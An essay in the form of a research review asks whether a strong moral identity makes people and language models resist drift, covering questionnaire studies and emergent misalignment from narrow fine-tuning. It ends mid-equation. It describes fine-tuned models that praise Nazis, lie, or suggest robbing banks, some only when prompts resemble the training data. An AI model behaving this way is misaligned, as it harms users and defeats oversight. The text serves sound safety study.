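# Does a strong moral identity resist drift? Evidence from people and language models

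## What moral identity, persona and drift mean

Moral identity is the degree to which being a moral person is central to someone's sense of self. Psychologists took up the idea in the 1980s, partly to explain why sound moral reasoning does not always lead to moral conduct. People with a stronger moral identity behave somewhat better on average, but whether they also resist change under pressure is a separate question. Since 2025, researchers have asked a similar question about language models, whose character can change after a small amount of further training.

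Drift here means a lasting shift in conduct or character away from an earlier baseline, beyond ordinary variation between situations. Suppose a manager asks two employees each to falsify one small figure in a quarterly report. One regards honesty as a large part of who they are. The other approves of honesty but would not mention it in a self-description. If both give in, that is a lapse, and a single lapse is weak evidence about character. It becomes drift if their conduct settles at a new level, so that a year later they routinely adjust figures. The question is whether the first employee drifts less than the second.

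Suppose a developer takes two language models, both careful and polite with users, and trains each a little further on the same file of bad medical advice. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI in the training text affects a model's later behaviour, used such a file, which paired ordinary health questions with plausible but dangerous answers. As expected, both models will now give bad medical advice. The question here is whether they also change on questions unrelated to medicine, and whether the model with the stronger character changes less. Resistance here means how little a person or model drifts under a given pressure, compared with others under the same pressure.

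### How psychologists measure moral identity

The most common measure of moral identity is a questionnaire by Aquino and Reed (2002), in *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity*. They asked 228 business students to list the qualities of a moral person, merged the synonyms, and kept the nine traits that at least 30% of the students had named: caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind. Respondents read these traits, picture a person with them (either themselves or someone else), and then rate statements from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree". Aquino and Reed did not intend the list to be complete, because they assumed that moral traits are linked in memory and that reading nine of them would bring to mind any others that matter to the respondent.

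The scale has ten statements, cut down from 13, with five for each of two subscales. Internalization is the private side. Three of its statements are about whether having the traits would feel good, whether they are an important part of who one is, and whether one strongly desires them. The other two are worded in reverse, and are about being ashamed to have the traits and not finding them important. Symbolization is the public side, and covers whether a person's clothes, hobbies, reading, memberships and activities show others that they have the traits. One of the dropped statements was that the traits are an important part of "my sense of self". That is nearly the definition of moral identity, but the statement overlapped slightly too much with the public ones to pass the cutoff.

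To score the scale, the researcher reverses the answers to the two negative statements, so that a 1 becomes a 5, and averages each subscale separately. Someone who answers 5, 4 and 5 to the positive internalization statements and 1 and 2 to the negative ones scores 4.6.

That score was the average for the 347 university alumni in Aquino and Reed's study, although it suggests a very strong moral identity. The standard deviation was 0.4, so a person one standard deviation above the mean reaches the top of the scale. Symbolization scores were lower and more spread out, with a mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The internalization score can identify people who care unusually little about being moral, but it can hardly distinguish committed people from very committed ones, which limits its use in forecasting who will drift.

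When 148 students filled in the scale again after four to six weeks, their two internalization scores correlated at only .49, compared with .71 for symbolization. Aquino and Reed concluded that moral identity is not a stable trait and becomes more or less salient with context. Some of the instability may instead come from scores bunching near the top of the scale, which tends to lower such correlations. Either way, people's rankings on internalization change too much within six weeks to be a reliable basis for predicting their conduct a year later.

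Respondents can also answer the scale in ways that flatter themselves. Bock and Tufte (2023) listed social desirability first among the limitations of existing measures, and noted that this one has only moral content. Aquino and Reed had tested for this and found weak correlations with a measure of impression management (.18 for internalization and .26 for symbolization). Internalization, but not symbolization, also correlated (.33) with a reaction-time test of how readily people associate themselves with moral traits, which is harder to fake. So the internalization subscale probably captures something beyond self-presentation. Researchers still use the two-part concept, and *Who Cares more about having moral traits?* (2026) compared internalization and symbolization across 67 countries.

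### What a persona is, and what fine-tuning changes

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers first adjust the weights using an enormous body of human writing, which includes all sorts of characters, so the resulting model can continue text in the voice of almost any character. Later stages, together called post-training, teach the model to answer as one character, a helpful and harmless assistant. A model's persona is the character it enacts when it answers, usually the Assistant persona. The word does not imply that the model has the kind of sense of self that people are assumed to have in the questionnaire.

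A model can still play the other characters after post-training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and examined the models' internal activity. They concluded that post-training moves a model towards the Assistant persona but holds it there only loosely.

Researchers look inside a model by examining its activations, the temporary numbers that each layer computes while the model processes text. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next, activations change with every word. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers. At each layer, the model's state at a given word is a list of 5,120 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. Nadaf ran the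 same response through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Because the words of the response were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Averaging such a difference over many words gives a direction in the space. A persona direction is one along which a character or trait becomes more or less expressed. To test a candidate, researchers add it to the activations while the model is answering, which they call steering, and see whether the character changes.

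Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights. It trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, adjusting the weights a little for each batch so that the given answers become more probable. Narrow fine-tuning uses only one kind of example, such as bad medical advice.

Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). The original weights stay frozen and training changes only a small add-on, the adapter. In the notation of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, each weight matrix W becomes

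W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a constant. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. If W has 5,120 rows and columns, it holds about 26 million numbers. At rank 32, a common choice in this field, B and A together hold about 330,000, or 1.25% as many.

An adapter may not be a fair stand-in for ordinary fine-tuning in studies of drift. Thinking Machines found that the two methods learn equally well on small and medium-sized datasets, but *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that they leave weight matrices with very different structure. Equal performance on the task therefore does not guarantee equal side effects, which are what matter for drift.

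### Emergent misalignment

The best-known side effect is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful data behaves harmfully on a wide range of unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant gave users insecure code they had not asked for, without warning them. The fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

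How often it did so depends on the questions. In the usual procedure, a second model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and a coherent answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment. Nadaf gives the original rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues chose the eight after the fact because the answers were interesting, so the 6% figure is probably the better guide to how widespread the change was. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and got 7.5% on the eight questions, compared with 0.2% for a copy trained on secure code.

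In an influential control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code the same but rewrote the users' requests to ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone could not have caused the misalignment. Betley and colleagues hypothesized that slipping insecure code to an unsuspecting user implies malicious intent, while providing it for a class does not.

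The control's results have turned out to be less clear than they first looked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 on the same data. After training on the educational version, GPT-4.1 still seemed fine on the standard questions. But when they worded the questions to resemble the educational training examples, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. In the much smaller model that Nadaf tested, the educational version did not lead to less misalignment than plain insecure code, as expected from the earlier results. The model gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time after the educational version and 1.8 to 5.2% after plain insecure code. There is good evidence that implied intent matters in GPT-4o, but it is uncertain whether this holds generally.

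The basic effect, however, has been reproduced with many kinds of data. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that training on wrong answers in any one of many domains can produce it. For example, after training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists other triggers, including training that rewards cheating on harmless tasks and data on odd aesthetic preferences.

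Models differ a good deal in their response, though. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on the insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. All 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and that advice is closer to the harms their test questions covered. A theory of strong character would have to explain why models differ after the same training.

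### Four things "strength" can mean

A strong character could mean one that is good, central, consistent or hard to change. These meanings are easy to confuse, and a character can be strong in one sense but not another.

A character's goodness is how honest, kind or harmless it is. Lu and colleagues separate constructing a good persona from stabilizing it, because a model with a well-behaved Assistant persona can still slip out of it, for instance in a long conversation with a distressed user. They call this "persona drift", but it happens without any change to the weights, so it is more fleeting than drift in the sense used here. There is even some evidence that models with better characters resist drift less. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60 between starting score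 and change. I would not rely on that result, because a high score leaves more room to fall, and the starting score did not predict the gap between insecure and secure training (−0.15, not significant). The better-aligned models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

The moral identity questionnaire is meant to measure centrality, or how central moral traits are to a person's self-image. A person can place fairness at the centre of their self-image and still have poor judgment about what is fair. For models, the nearest equivalent is the position of the usual persona among all the characters the model can play. This position can be described, for example, along the Assistant Axis, the persona direction that runs from the average of many role-played characters to the default Assistant persona.

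Consistency is the extent to which a character appears across different situations. Aquino and Reed predicted that people with a more important moral identity would draw on it in a wider range of situations, but their moral identity score does not measure this. In models, the gap between situations can be large. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, so those questions alone would have made its character look consistent. The rate was 25% when an added instruction told it to format answers as a Python string, which resembles the coding data.

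The remaining meaning is being hard to move, which is resistance itself. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on the same 13 datasets and measured how far each shifted towards eight kinds of bad behaviour, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Low drift is evidence of resistance only if the models were under the same pressure, and Qwen3.8-27B may not have been. It has an unusual design, and in 48 of its 64 layers the fine-tuning adapter left the part that passes information between words untouched, so the training may barely have reached whatever it would have needed to change.

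Strength of character here means how firmly a model holds a persona before the later training begins, so it has to be tested at that point. If we called a model's character strong because it did not drift, explaining the lack of drift by that strength would be circular.

### Protection and prediction

If some training or upbringing strengthens character in one of these senses, it could protect against drift, meaning that the group that received it would drift less on average than the group that did not. OpenAI researchers rewarded two versions of the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers or vulnerable code. The version previously trained to refuse harmful requests became less misaligned than the version without that training. Because this compares only two kinds of model, it leaves open whether a model with slightly more of the protective quality would resist drift slightly more.

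Prediction requires that graded relationship. To test for it, researchers measure the strength of each individual's moral identity beforehand, apply the same pressure to everyone, and check whether higher scorers drift less. For example, after fine-tuning, ten models with special character training might give bad answers 2 to 6% of the time, while ten models without it do so 15 to 25% of the time. The character training clearly protects the models. But if the trained models that score highest on a test of character end up at 6% as often as at 2%, the test doesn't improve on predictions based only on which models had the training.

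A test of character could also predict drift even if raising a model's score didn't prevent it. In Schreiber and Goldstein's data, larger models tended to degrade more, and the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. If larger models also happened to score lower on the test, it would predict drift quite well, but raising a model's score might not protect it.

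The same distinction applies to the two employees. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, found an average correlation of .22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. That correlation concerns how well people behave, so it doesn't show whether moral identity predicts how much their behaviour changes. Testing this would require each employee's moral identity score from before the manager's request, and a record of their conduct from both before and well after it.

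## Why a strong identity might resist change, and why it might not

Psychologists have two main accounts of how moral identity affects conduct. According to Augusto Blasi, an employee who regards honesty as a large part of who they are should refuse when a manager asks for a false figure. In the social-cognitive account, whether the employee refuses depends on what else the situation brings to mind.

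### Acting consistently with oneself

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg assumed that people who understand moral principles will feel compelled to act on them. By 1980 Blasi doubted this, because studies had found only a moderate link between moral reasoning and moral action. His self-model, published in 1983, was meant to fill the gap between the two. *Identity as a Source of Moral Motivation* (Hardy and Carlo, 2005) describes how it works. A person first judges what would be right. They may then judge whether they are personally responsible for doing it, so that the action becomes "strictly necessary for the individual". This second judgment depends largely on how central being moral is to their sense of self. The motive to act then comes from a general human wish to live consistently with that sense of self.

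Both employees in the example think falsifying the figure is wrong. The one who sees honesty as central to their identity is more likely to feel personally responsible for refusing, and to feel that giving in would betray who they are.

Blasi later added that it matters how people hold their ideals. Some people see their honesty as a trait they happen to have, like a quick temper or a good memory. Others feel that they have chosen it, that it is fragile and that they are responsible for protecting it. The motive should be strongest in people who feel this responsibility, and they should also be the ones to notice a lapse and correct it. Daniel Lapsley draws a similar prediction from the self-model, that only a deeply rooted moral sense can sustain the effort to live up to one's commitments. The standard questionnaire measures how much moral traits matter to people, but not whether they feel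 responsible for protecting them.

Larry Nucci objected to the idea that people act morally to stay consistent with themselves. His objection matters for drift because people can restore consistency after a lapse in two ways. An employee who has falsified figures can stop, or can decide that honesty in quarterly reports was never really part of who they are. Blasi answered that people build a moral identity because they already care about morality, and that they keep that reason for acting well. His answer is reasonable, but it means that some of the steadiness comes from caring about morality, which a measure of identity may not detect.

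### An identity has to be active

In the social-cognitive account, moral identity is a structure in memory that links moral traits, values, goals and habits of action. Aquino, Freeman and colleagues (2009), in *Testing a Social-Cognitive Model of Moral Behavior*, observe that people have many identities, such as parent, colleague and friend, and can keep only a few in mind at once. Moral identity guides conduct only while it is active. It becomes active more easily in people for whom it is central, but a situation that brings a competing identity to mind can still displace it.

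Like Blasi, Aquino and colleagues treat the wish for self-consistency as the motive, but they disagree with him about when it operates. Their version also explains quick decisions better. Blasi wanted moral action to come from conscious moral reasons, but Xu and Ma (2015), in *How can a deontological decision lead to moral behavior*, note that much of everyday morality may be fast and automatic.

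The account implies, surprisingly, that a financial incentive should change the conduct of people with a strong moral identity more than that of other people, whose moral identity was dormant anyway and so cannot be displaced. Aquino and colleagues tested this with 112 pairs of business students, who negotiated a starting salary as manager and job candidate. The manager knew that the job would disappear in six months, and the candidate asked for a guarantee of two years. Some managers would win a cash prize for agreeing the lowest salary, while others could win it only in a random draw.

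Among the 57 managers who scored higher on internalization, the odds of lying were about 7.5 times as high with the incentive as without it. Among the 55 who scored lower, the incentive made no detectable difference. Only about 25 managers (22%) lied, so the estimate is very imprecise. It also measures only how much the incentive changed the odds of lying. Managers with a strong moral identity may have been more honest without the incentive, and could still have been no less honest than the others with it.

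A smaller study of 55 students looked at the proposed mechanism. Students ranked five descriptions by how well each matched who they were at that moment, with 5 as the best match. The average rank of "a moral person" was 3.75 without the incentive and 2.91 with it. Students with a strong moral identity accounted for most of the difference.

Reminders seem to have the opposite effect. In another experiment, 33 students chose 20 times between keeping points and sharing them, while false feedback showed most of their group keeping theirs. Some had first written a story about themselves using words such as "caring" and "fair", and others had used words for household objects. Among students with a strong moral identity, those who had used the moral words cooperated in about two more of the last four choices. Only eight such students were in each condition, so this is suggestive at best.

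Both accounts imply that the more honest employee behaves better on average. But if the manager offers a bonus for the false figure, the gap between the two employees should remain under Blasi's model and shrink under the social-cognitive account. None of these three experiments tested drift, since each measured conduct or intentions within a single session. But daily talk of bonuses at work could keep an employee's moral identity inactive for years, and the resulting conduct would look like drift even if the employee's questionnaire score had not changed.

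### Training examples as evidence about a character

The closest thing to a self-model for language models is the persona selection model, which Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out in *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026). They compare a language model to an author who can write many characters, one of which is the Assistant. They credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

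In the persona selection model, a language model first learns a probability distribution over characters from human writing. This distribution includes many hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each later training example is evidence for the hypotheses under which the Assistant would give that response, making them more likely and the others less likely. The result after training is still a distribution, so the wording of a conversation can shift it further.

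This gives a simple explanation of emergent misalignment, close to the one Betley and colleagues had suggested. Training on insecure code that nobody asked for raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious in general, but training on insecure code requested for a class does not. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and for playing a bully in a school play. The explanation also covers cases with no moral content. After training on archaic bird names, a model answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states.

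Context also counts as evidence, so a model can enact a good character in one setting and a bad one in another, much as people do in the social-cognitive account. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, described an example in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026). His team trained a model on ordinary recipes and a few seafood recipes that contained something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

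Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and there is some evidence that fine-tuning does more than choose between characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that it also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart. They had GPT-4o answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. The share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code, which means much of the increase comes from fine-tuning of any kind. If Costa and Vicente are right, the Assistant persona could weaken without another character replacing it.

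### How much a strong start is worth

If training examples are evidence, Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much a strong starting character should help. Suppose that the Assistant is either good or bad, and that before fine-tuning the odds are 1,000 to 1 that it is good. Suppose also that each harmful example is 1.01 times as probable if the Assistant is bad. After n examples, the odds that it is good are

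1,000 / 1.01ⁿ

and they reach 1 to 1 when n = ln(1,000) / ln(1.01), or after about 695 examples.

With starting odds of a million to 1, it takes about 1,389 examples. That is only twice as many as with odds of 1,000 to 1, because the number of examples depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. If each example is half as strong as evidence, with a ratio of 1.005 instead of 1.01, a character that starts at 1,000 to 1 withstands about 1,386 examples, which is nearly the same effect as squaring its starting odds.

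The insecure code dataset had 6,000 examples. If each favoured the bad character by 1.01 to 1, together they would favour it by about 10²⁶ to 1, far more than enough to overcome either starting point. If each favoured it by only 1.001 to 1, the total would be about 400 to 1, which would not displace even the weaker character. On these assumptions, a developer would gain more by changing what the examples imply about the Assistant than by strengthening its character beforehand.

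This is only an illustration, and it assumes that the examples are independent. In practice, the thousandth piece of insecure code probably adds little evidence about its author beyond what the first few hundred provided. If the 6,000 examples counted as only 600 independent ones, they would favour the bad character by about 390 to 1, which would not be enough to displace either starting character.

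The illustration also implies far too much misalignment. Odds of 10²⁶ to 1 would make nearly every answer bad, but the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 6% of the questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. If that rate is the probability of the bad character, and the starting odds were 1,000 to 1 against it, then each example favoured the bad character by only about 1.0007 to 1. With the same evidence, starting odds of a million to 1 against it would have kept the rate below 0.01%. The strength of the original identity hardly matters when the evidence is overwhelming, but it could matter a great deal when the evidence is only strong enough to change some of the answers, as it seems to have been here.

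### One lever that moves everything

A strong character may not resist change, because training tends to find the easiest change that fits the data. If a model's good traits are bound together in one well-formed character, changing that character may be easier than adding an exception to it. Evans made a version of this argument to Qureshi. An assistant that sabotages Python code but is honest and kind about everything else would have a very strange personality, one that hardly ever appears in human writing. A generally malicious character is more familiar, and so more probable from the start.

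Suppose we add a third hypothesis to the arithmetic, so that the Assistant could be good, bad in general, or bad only when writing code. Examples of insecure code are equally probable under both bad hypotheses, so no number of them can change the odds between the two. If general badness was 10,000 times as probable as the narrow kind before training, it will still be 10,000 times as probable afterwards. Linking the good traits more tightly could worsen the problem by making a narrow exception even less plausible. This would fit a finding that removing the prompt that gives a model its identity reduces emergent misalignment.

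A strong identity could still resist change. Training that makes general malice less probable, without making a narrow exception less probable by the same factor, would slow the change and help confine it. Data can also favour the exception directly. In the recipe experiment, the ordinary recipes were evidence against a generally malicious cook, but they were consistent with a cook who was dangerous only around seafood. Evans said that there is no full explanation yet for why the change spreads, since neural networks can learn narrow habits.

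Evans also expects the reverse effect, in which training a misaligned model on a small set of very ethical examples improves its behaviour more widely. But even if the two effects were equally strong, the improvement would help developers less than the damage would hurt them, because they want a very specific kind of good character and almost perfect reliability, while nearly any kind of bad character is a problem.

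### Excuses, and strong characters that are bad

A strong moral identity could also make misconduct easier to excuse. Someone who is sure they are a good person may feel entitled to an exception. Psychologists call this effect moral licensing and have tested it in many experiments. The honest employee might reason that after ten years of accurate reports, one adjusted figure does not make them dishonest.

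One reply, suggested by Blasi's distinction between ways of holding an ideal, is that the excuse should appeal most to people who treat their honesty as an established fact and least to people who feel they have to protect it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can say that anyone who uses the excuse lacked the right kind of identity. The distinction helps only if researchers measure which kind of identity people have before any lapse.

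An innocent explanation of the training data is the closest thing a model has to an excuse, and it may help the model resist drift. A model trained to write insecure code for a security class still learns to write it, but has less reason to become malicious elsewhere. A strong starting character could make innocent explanations more likely, because if malice is very improbable to begin with, a misunderstanding or an unstated request better explains an odd example. The protection may be incomplete, though, since GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for educational purposes still gave misaligned answers when questions resembled the training examples.

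Another objection is that a strong identity protects bad characters as well as good ones. The arithmetic is the same for both, so a malicious persona with starting odds of a million to 1 would be just as hard to correct. People can also be firmly committed to a mistaken view of what is right. Reynolds and Ceranic (2007) surveyed more than 500 students and managers for *The Effects of Moral Judgment and Moral Identity on Moral Behavior*. They found that where social consensus was not high, the effect of moral identity depended on people's moral judgments.

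This objection is correct, but it concerns whether a strong character is desirable, and it presupposes that such a character resists change, which is the point in dispute. In practice, it is a reason to check a model's character carefully before trying to entrench it.

### Whether models spring back

The most pessimistic theory is that training a model harder makes it revert faster. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, called this elasticity. They compared a model to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a stiff spring less than a soft one, and in their theory the size of a dataset plays the role of stiffness:

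F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔKLᵢ

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and ΔKLᵢ is the change in how far the model's predictions are from that dataset. The original training text is vastly larger than the data later used to train the model to be safe, so a small amount of further training should disturb the safe behaviour far more than the behaviour learned from the original text.

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions on models that are now old and small. The first was that a model should move back towards its original state more easily than away from it. This held in every comparison, though sometimes the difference was very small (in one case, a training loss of 0.1719 compared with 0.1721). The second was that better-trained models should rebound more. To test this, they trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe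 answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster and they ended up less safe. The rebound also grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

If this held generally, strengthening a character would be self-defeating. But a model trained briefly on a few thousand examples of safe answers may behave differently from one whose character a developer has built up over many stages. Elasticity also fits emergent misalignment poorly. A general pull towards the original text should affect a model trained on secure code too, yet the GPT-4o copy that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on secure code hardly changed.

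Later work still finds that safety training is easy to reverse, but it complicates the explanation. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that the choice of fine-tuning examples matters even when all of them are harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 examples from an ordinary instruction dataset. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 18.4% when they chose the examples that changed the weights most, but only to 5.8% when they chose examples that changed the weights moderately. Dataset size cannot explain the difference, because both sets were the same size. Many of the damaging examples were questions with very short answers, unlike the model's usual wordy style.

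Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, gave small models safety training of different lengths and then reversed it. The models returned quickly to their starting point however long the safety training had lasted. But models that had learned safety from more diverse answers lost it more slowly than models that had learned from answers in one fixed template, even when the researchers compared them at the same level of safety. The models had no safety training before the experiment, so the result may not carry over to a finished assistant.

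They also found that bad behaviour was unstable. A few steps of training on harmless answers removed most of the emergent misalignment they had induced, which is some reassurance that bad characters can be changed. But when they trained the repaired models on the harmful data again, misalignment returned faster in those that had originally seen more of it. The researchers had matched these models on behaviour before the second exposure, so behaviour alone did not show which would change fastest.

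## Surveys and long-term studies of moral identity and conduct

There is plenty of evidence that people with a stronger moral identity behave somewhat better, but very little on whether they change less. Most studies measure identity and conduct only once, often in the same questionnaire. The few that follow people for weeks or years tend to track conduct or identity, but not both.

### How strong the link with conduct is

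Hertz and Krettenauer's average correlation of .22 comes from 111 studies in fields ranging from business to sport science, with more than 30,000 participants. The 95% confidence interval runs from .19 to .25, so the average is fairly precise. The correlation was almost the same for helping others (.22), avoiding antisocial behaviour (.22) and following the ethical standards of a profession or organization (.24). Hertz and Krettenauer had expected a stronger link with helping, because people have more choice about it, but they did not find one.

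How researchers measured behaviour mattered somewhat more. The correlation was .25 when participants described their own past behaviour or someone else described it, .19 for what participants said they would do, and .17 when researchers watched what they did. The smallest correlation, .11, came from ten studies, six of which used priming (a task that brings moral identity to mind) and four of which measured identity through reaction times. Such a brief reminder is a weak substitute for a lasting difference between people, so .11 is probably not the true size of the link once self-flattery is removed.

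The link also seemed weaker in collectivistic cultures (.14) than in individualistic ones (.23), but the difference was only marginally significant, and only ten of the studies came from collectivistic countries.

The average hides a lot of variety. Hertz and Krettenauer estimated that 82% of the variation between studies reflected real differences and not sampling error. We can get a rough idea of the size of those differences by taking the amount by which their heterogeneity statistic exceeded its expected value and dividing it by the number of participants:

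(558.6 − 110) / 34,662 ≈ 0.013

This is the variance of the true correlations, so their standard deviation is about .11. That would put them between about zero in some settings and about .44 in others.

The average could also be too high if studies that found weak or no effects went unpublished. Hertz and Krettenauer found no difference between published results and the 25 unpublished ones in their sample, and only a slight tendency for smaller studies to report larger effects. They calculated that it would take 5,066 missing studies with no effect to make the overall result nonsignificant. Missing studies are therefore unlikely to explain away the link, but its size could still be modestly exaggerated.

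A later meta-analysis by Lefebvre and Krettenauer (2019), *Linking moral identity with moral emotions*, found a similar pattern for emotions. Moral identity correlated .38 with how prone people are to moral emotions and .24 with what they felt at a particular moment. Feelings at one moment are a noisy measure of what a person usually feels, so this gap would appear even if moral identity mattered equally at all times. Noise may also explain why moral identity correlated less with single observed acts than with reports covering months or years.

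Hertz and Krettenauer's results do not support some researchers' earlier claim that moral identity was the best available predictor of moral behaviour. The effect they found is in the same range as several others. Earlier meta-analyses had found a correlation of .18 between the emotions that children and adolescents expect to feel after an action and their behaviour, moral judgment explains no more than 10% of the variance in behaviour, and the average effect in social psychology is about .21.

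### What a correlation of .22 means

Squaring .22 gives about .05, so differences in moral identity statistically account for about 5% of the variance in conduct. Splitting people at the median on both measures makes the relationship easier to picture. By a common rule of thumb, 61 of every 100 people with a stronger moral identity would then be in the better-behaved half, compared with 39 of every 100 with a weaker one.

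The rule of thumb is a little generous, because it assumes that the correlation is still .22 after the split, and splitting the scores throws information away. If both measures follow a bell curve, the share is

1/2 + arcsin(.22)/π ≈ .57

or 57 compared with 43. The same formula gives the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the stronger moral identity also behaves better. If we knew only which of the two employees cared more about being honest, and bet on that one to behave better, we would win 57% of the time. An employer choosing among thousands of applicants might gain something from odds like these, but they are of little use for judging one person.

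### Why better conduct is not steadier conduct

None of this shows that people with a strong moral identity are consistent. Imagine scoring an employee's honesty every quarter. A simple model of the score at quarter t is

yₜ = a + bt + eₜ

where a is the starting level, b is the drift per quarter and eₜ is ordinary variation. A survey usually captures something close to the average of y over the period its questions cover. An employee who starts at 90 and slides to 70 averages 80, while one who stays at 75 throughout averages 75. If the first has the stronger moral identity, the pair would count as evidence that moral identity goes with better conduct. It does, on average, but the first employee has drifted and the second has not.

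Comparing how much people's conduct ordinarily varies can exaggerate the steadying effect of moral identity. Someone who lies with probability p on each occasion has a variance of p(1 − p), which is about .02 for a person who lies 2% of the time and .21 for one who lies 30% of the time. The more honest person looks about ten times steadier just because they rarely lie. To show that moral identity makes people steadier, a study would have to find less variation than their average conduct already implies.

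### Studies that follow the same people

Nothing can predict who stays steady unless conduct is fairly stable. Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015), in *Eavesdropping on Character*, tested the stability of conduct without relying on self-reports. Participants wore a small recorder that switched on for 30 or 50 seconds every 9 to 18 minutes over a weekend. Three coders listened for 14 kinds of behaviour, such as apologizing, showing sympathy, bragging and blaming.

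Two groups wore the recorder on a second weekend, 11 arthritis patients after four weeks and 73 adults in a meditation trial after about ten. The scores for the two weekends correlated .47 on average in the first group and .52 in the second. Habits with no moral content, such as how often people used prepositions, were no more stable (.26 and .45).

Stability varied greatly between behaviours. In the larger group, the correlation was .58 for both showing affection and criticizing others, but only .05 for expressing gratitude and .01 for bragging. It was .83 for offering help, which is suspiciously high because the reliability of the coders' combined ratings of help was only .27. Scores that unreliable should not correlate so strongly unless they share some of their error. They could share it here because the same coders rated both of a participant's weekends, so a generous coder would raise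 both scores.

The recorder also misses cheating and other silent lapses. Bollich and colleagues acknowledged this, and noted that people may behave the same way on two weekends because their situations are similar. The correlation between weekends measures only whether people keep their rank, so it would miss a drift in which everyone became ruder by the same amount. The analysis also did not include moral identity, so it cannot show whether people who care more about being moral were more stable.

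Evidence on dishonesty comes from Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2025), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, who gave 1,916 people three opportunities to cheat, up to three years apart. The tasks made lying profitable without exposing the individual liar. In a typical task of this kind, people privately check whether they have won a prize and then report the result. If a quarter of them should win by chance and half report a win, about a third of those who lost must have lied:

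(.50 − .25) / (1 − .25) ≈ .33

Nobody knows which people cheated, so Thielmann and colleagues developed a statistical model to estimate whether the same people cheat each time. They also varied the size of the reward and whether it was money or escape from tedious work. In most cases, people were strongly consistent in whether they cheated.

This is the best evidence here that honesty persists for years. Thielmann and colleagues also found that two personality traits were related to both dishonesty and its consistency: Honesty-Humility, a tendency to deal fairly with others even when exploiting them would be safe, and the Dark Factor, the shared core of traits such as narcissism and callousness. But people can cheat consistently too, so consistency is not the same as resistance to becoming worse. And no one pressured the participants between the tasks the way the manager does in the example.

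Findings about Honesty-Humility may not hold for moral identity. *The antecedents of moral identity* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 110 studies with 44,441 participants, estimated the correlation between the two at .31. They therefore share only about 10% of their variance, so one could predict consistency even if the other does not. The paper also cites a longitudinal study that linked a more moral ideal self to less aggression. This is evidence about conduct, but it doesn't show that people with a more moral ideal self change less over time.

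Very few studies test whether moral identity predicts lower variability or less change. A direct test would fit the equation

later conduct = β × earlier conduct + γ × moral identity + error

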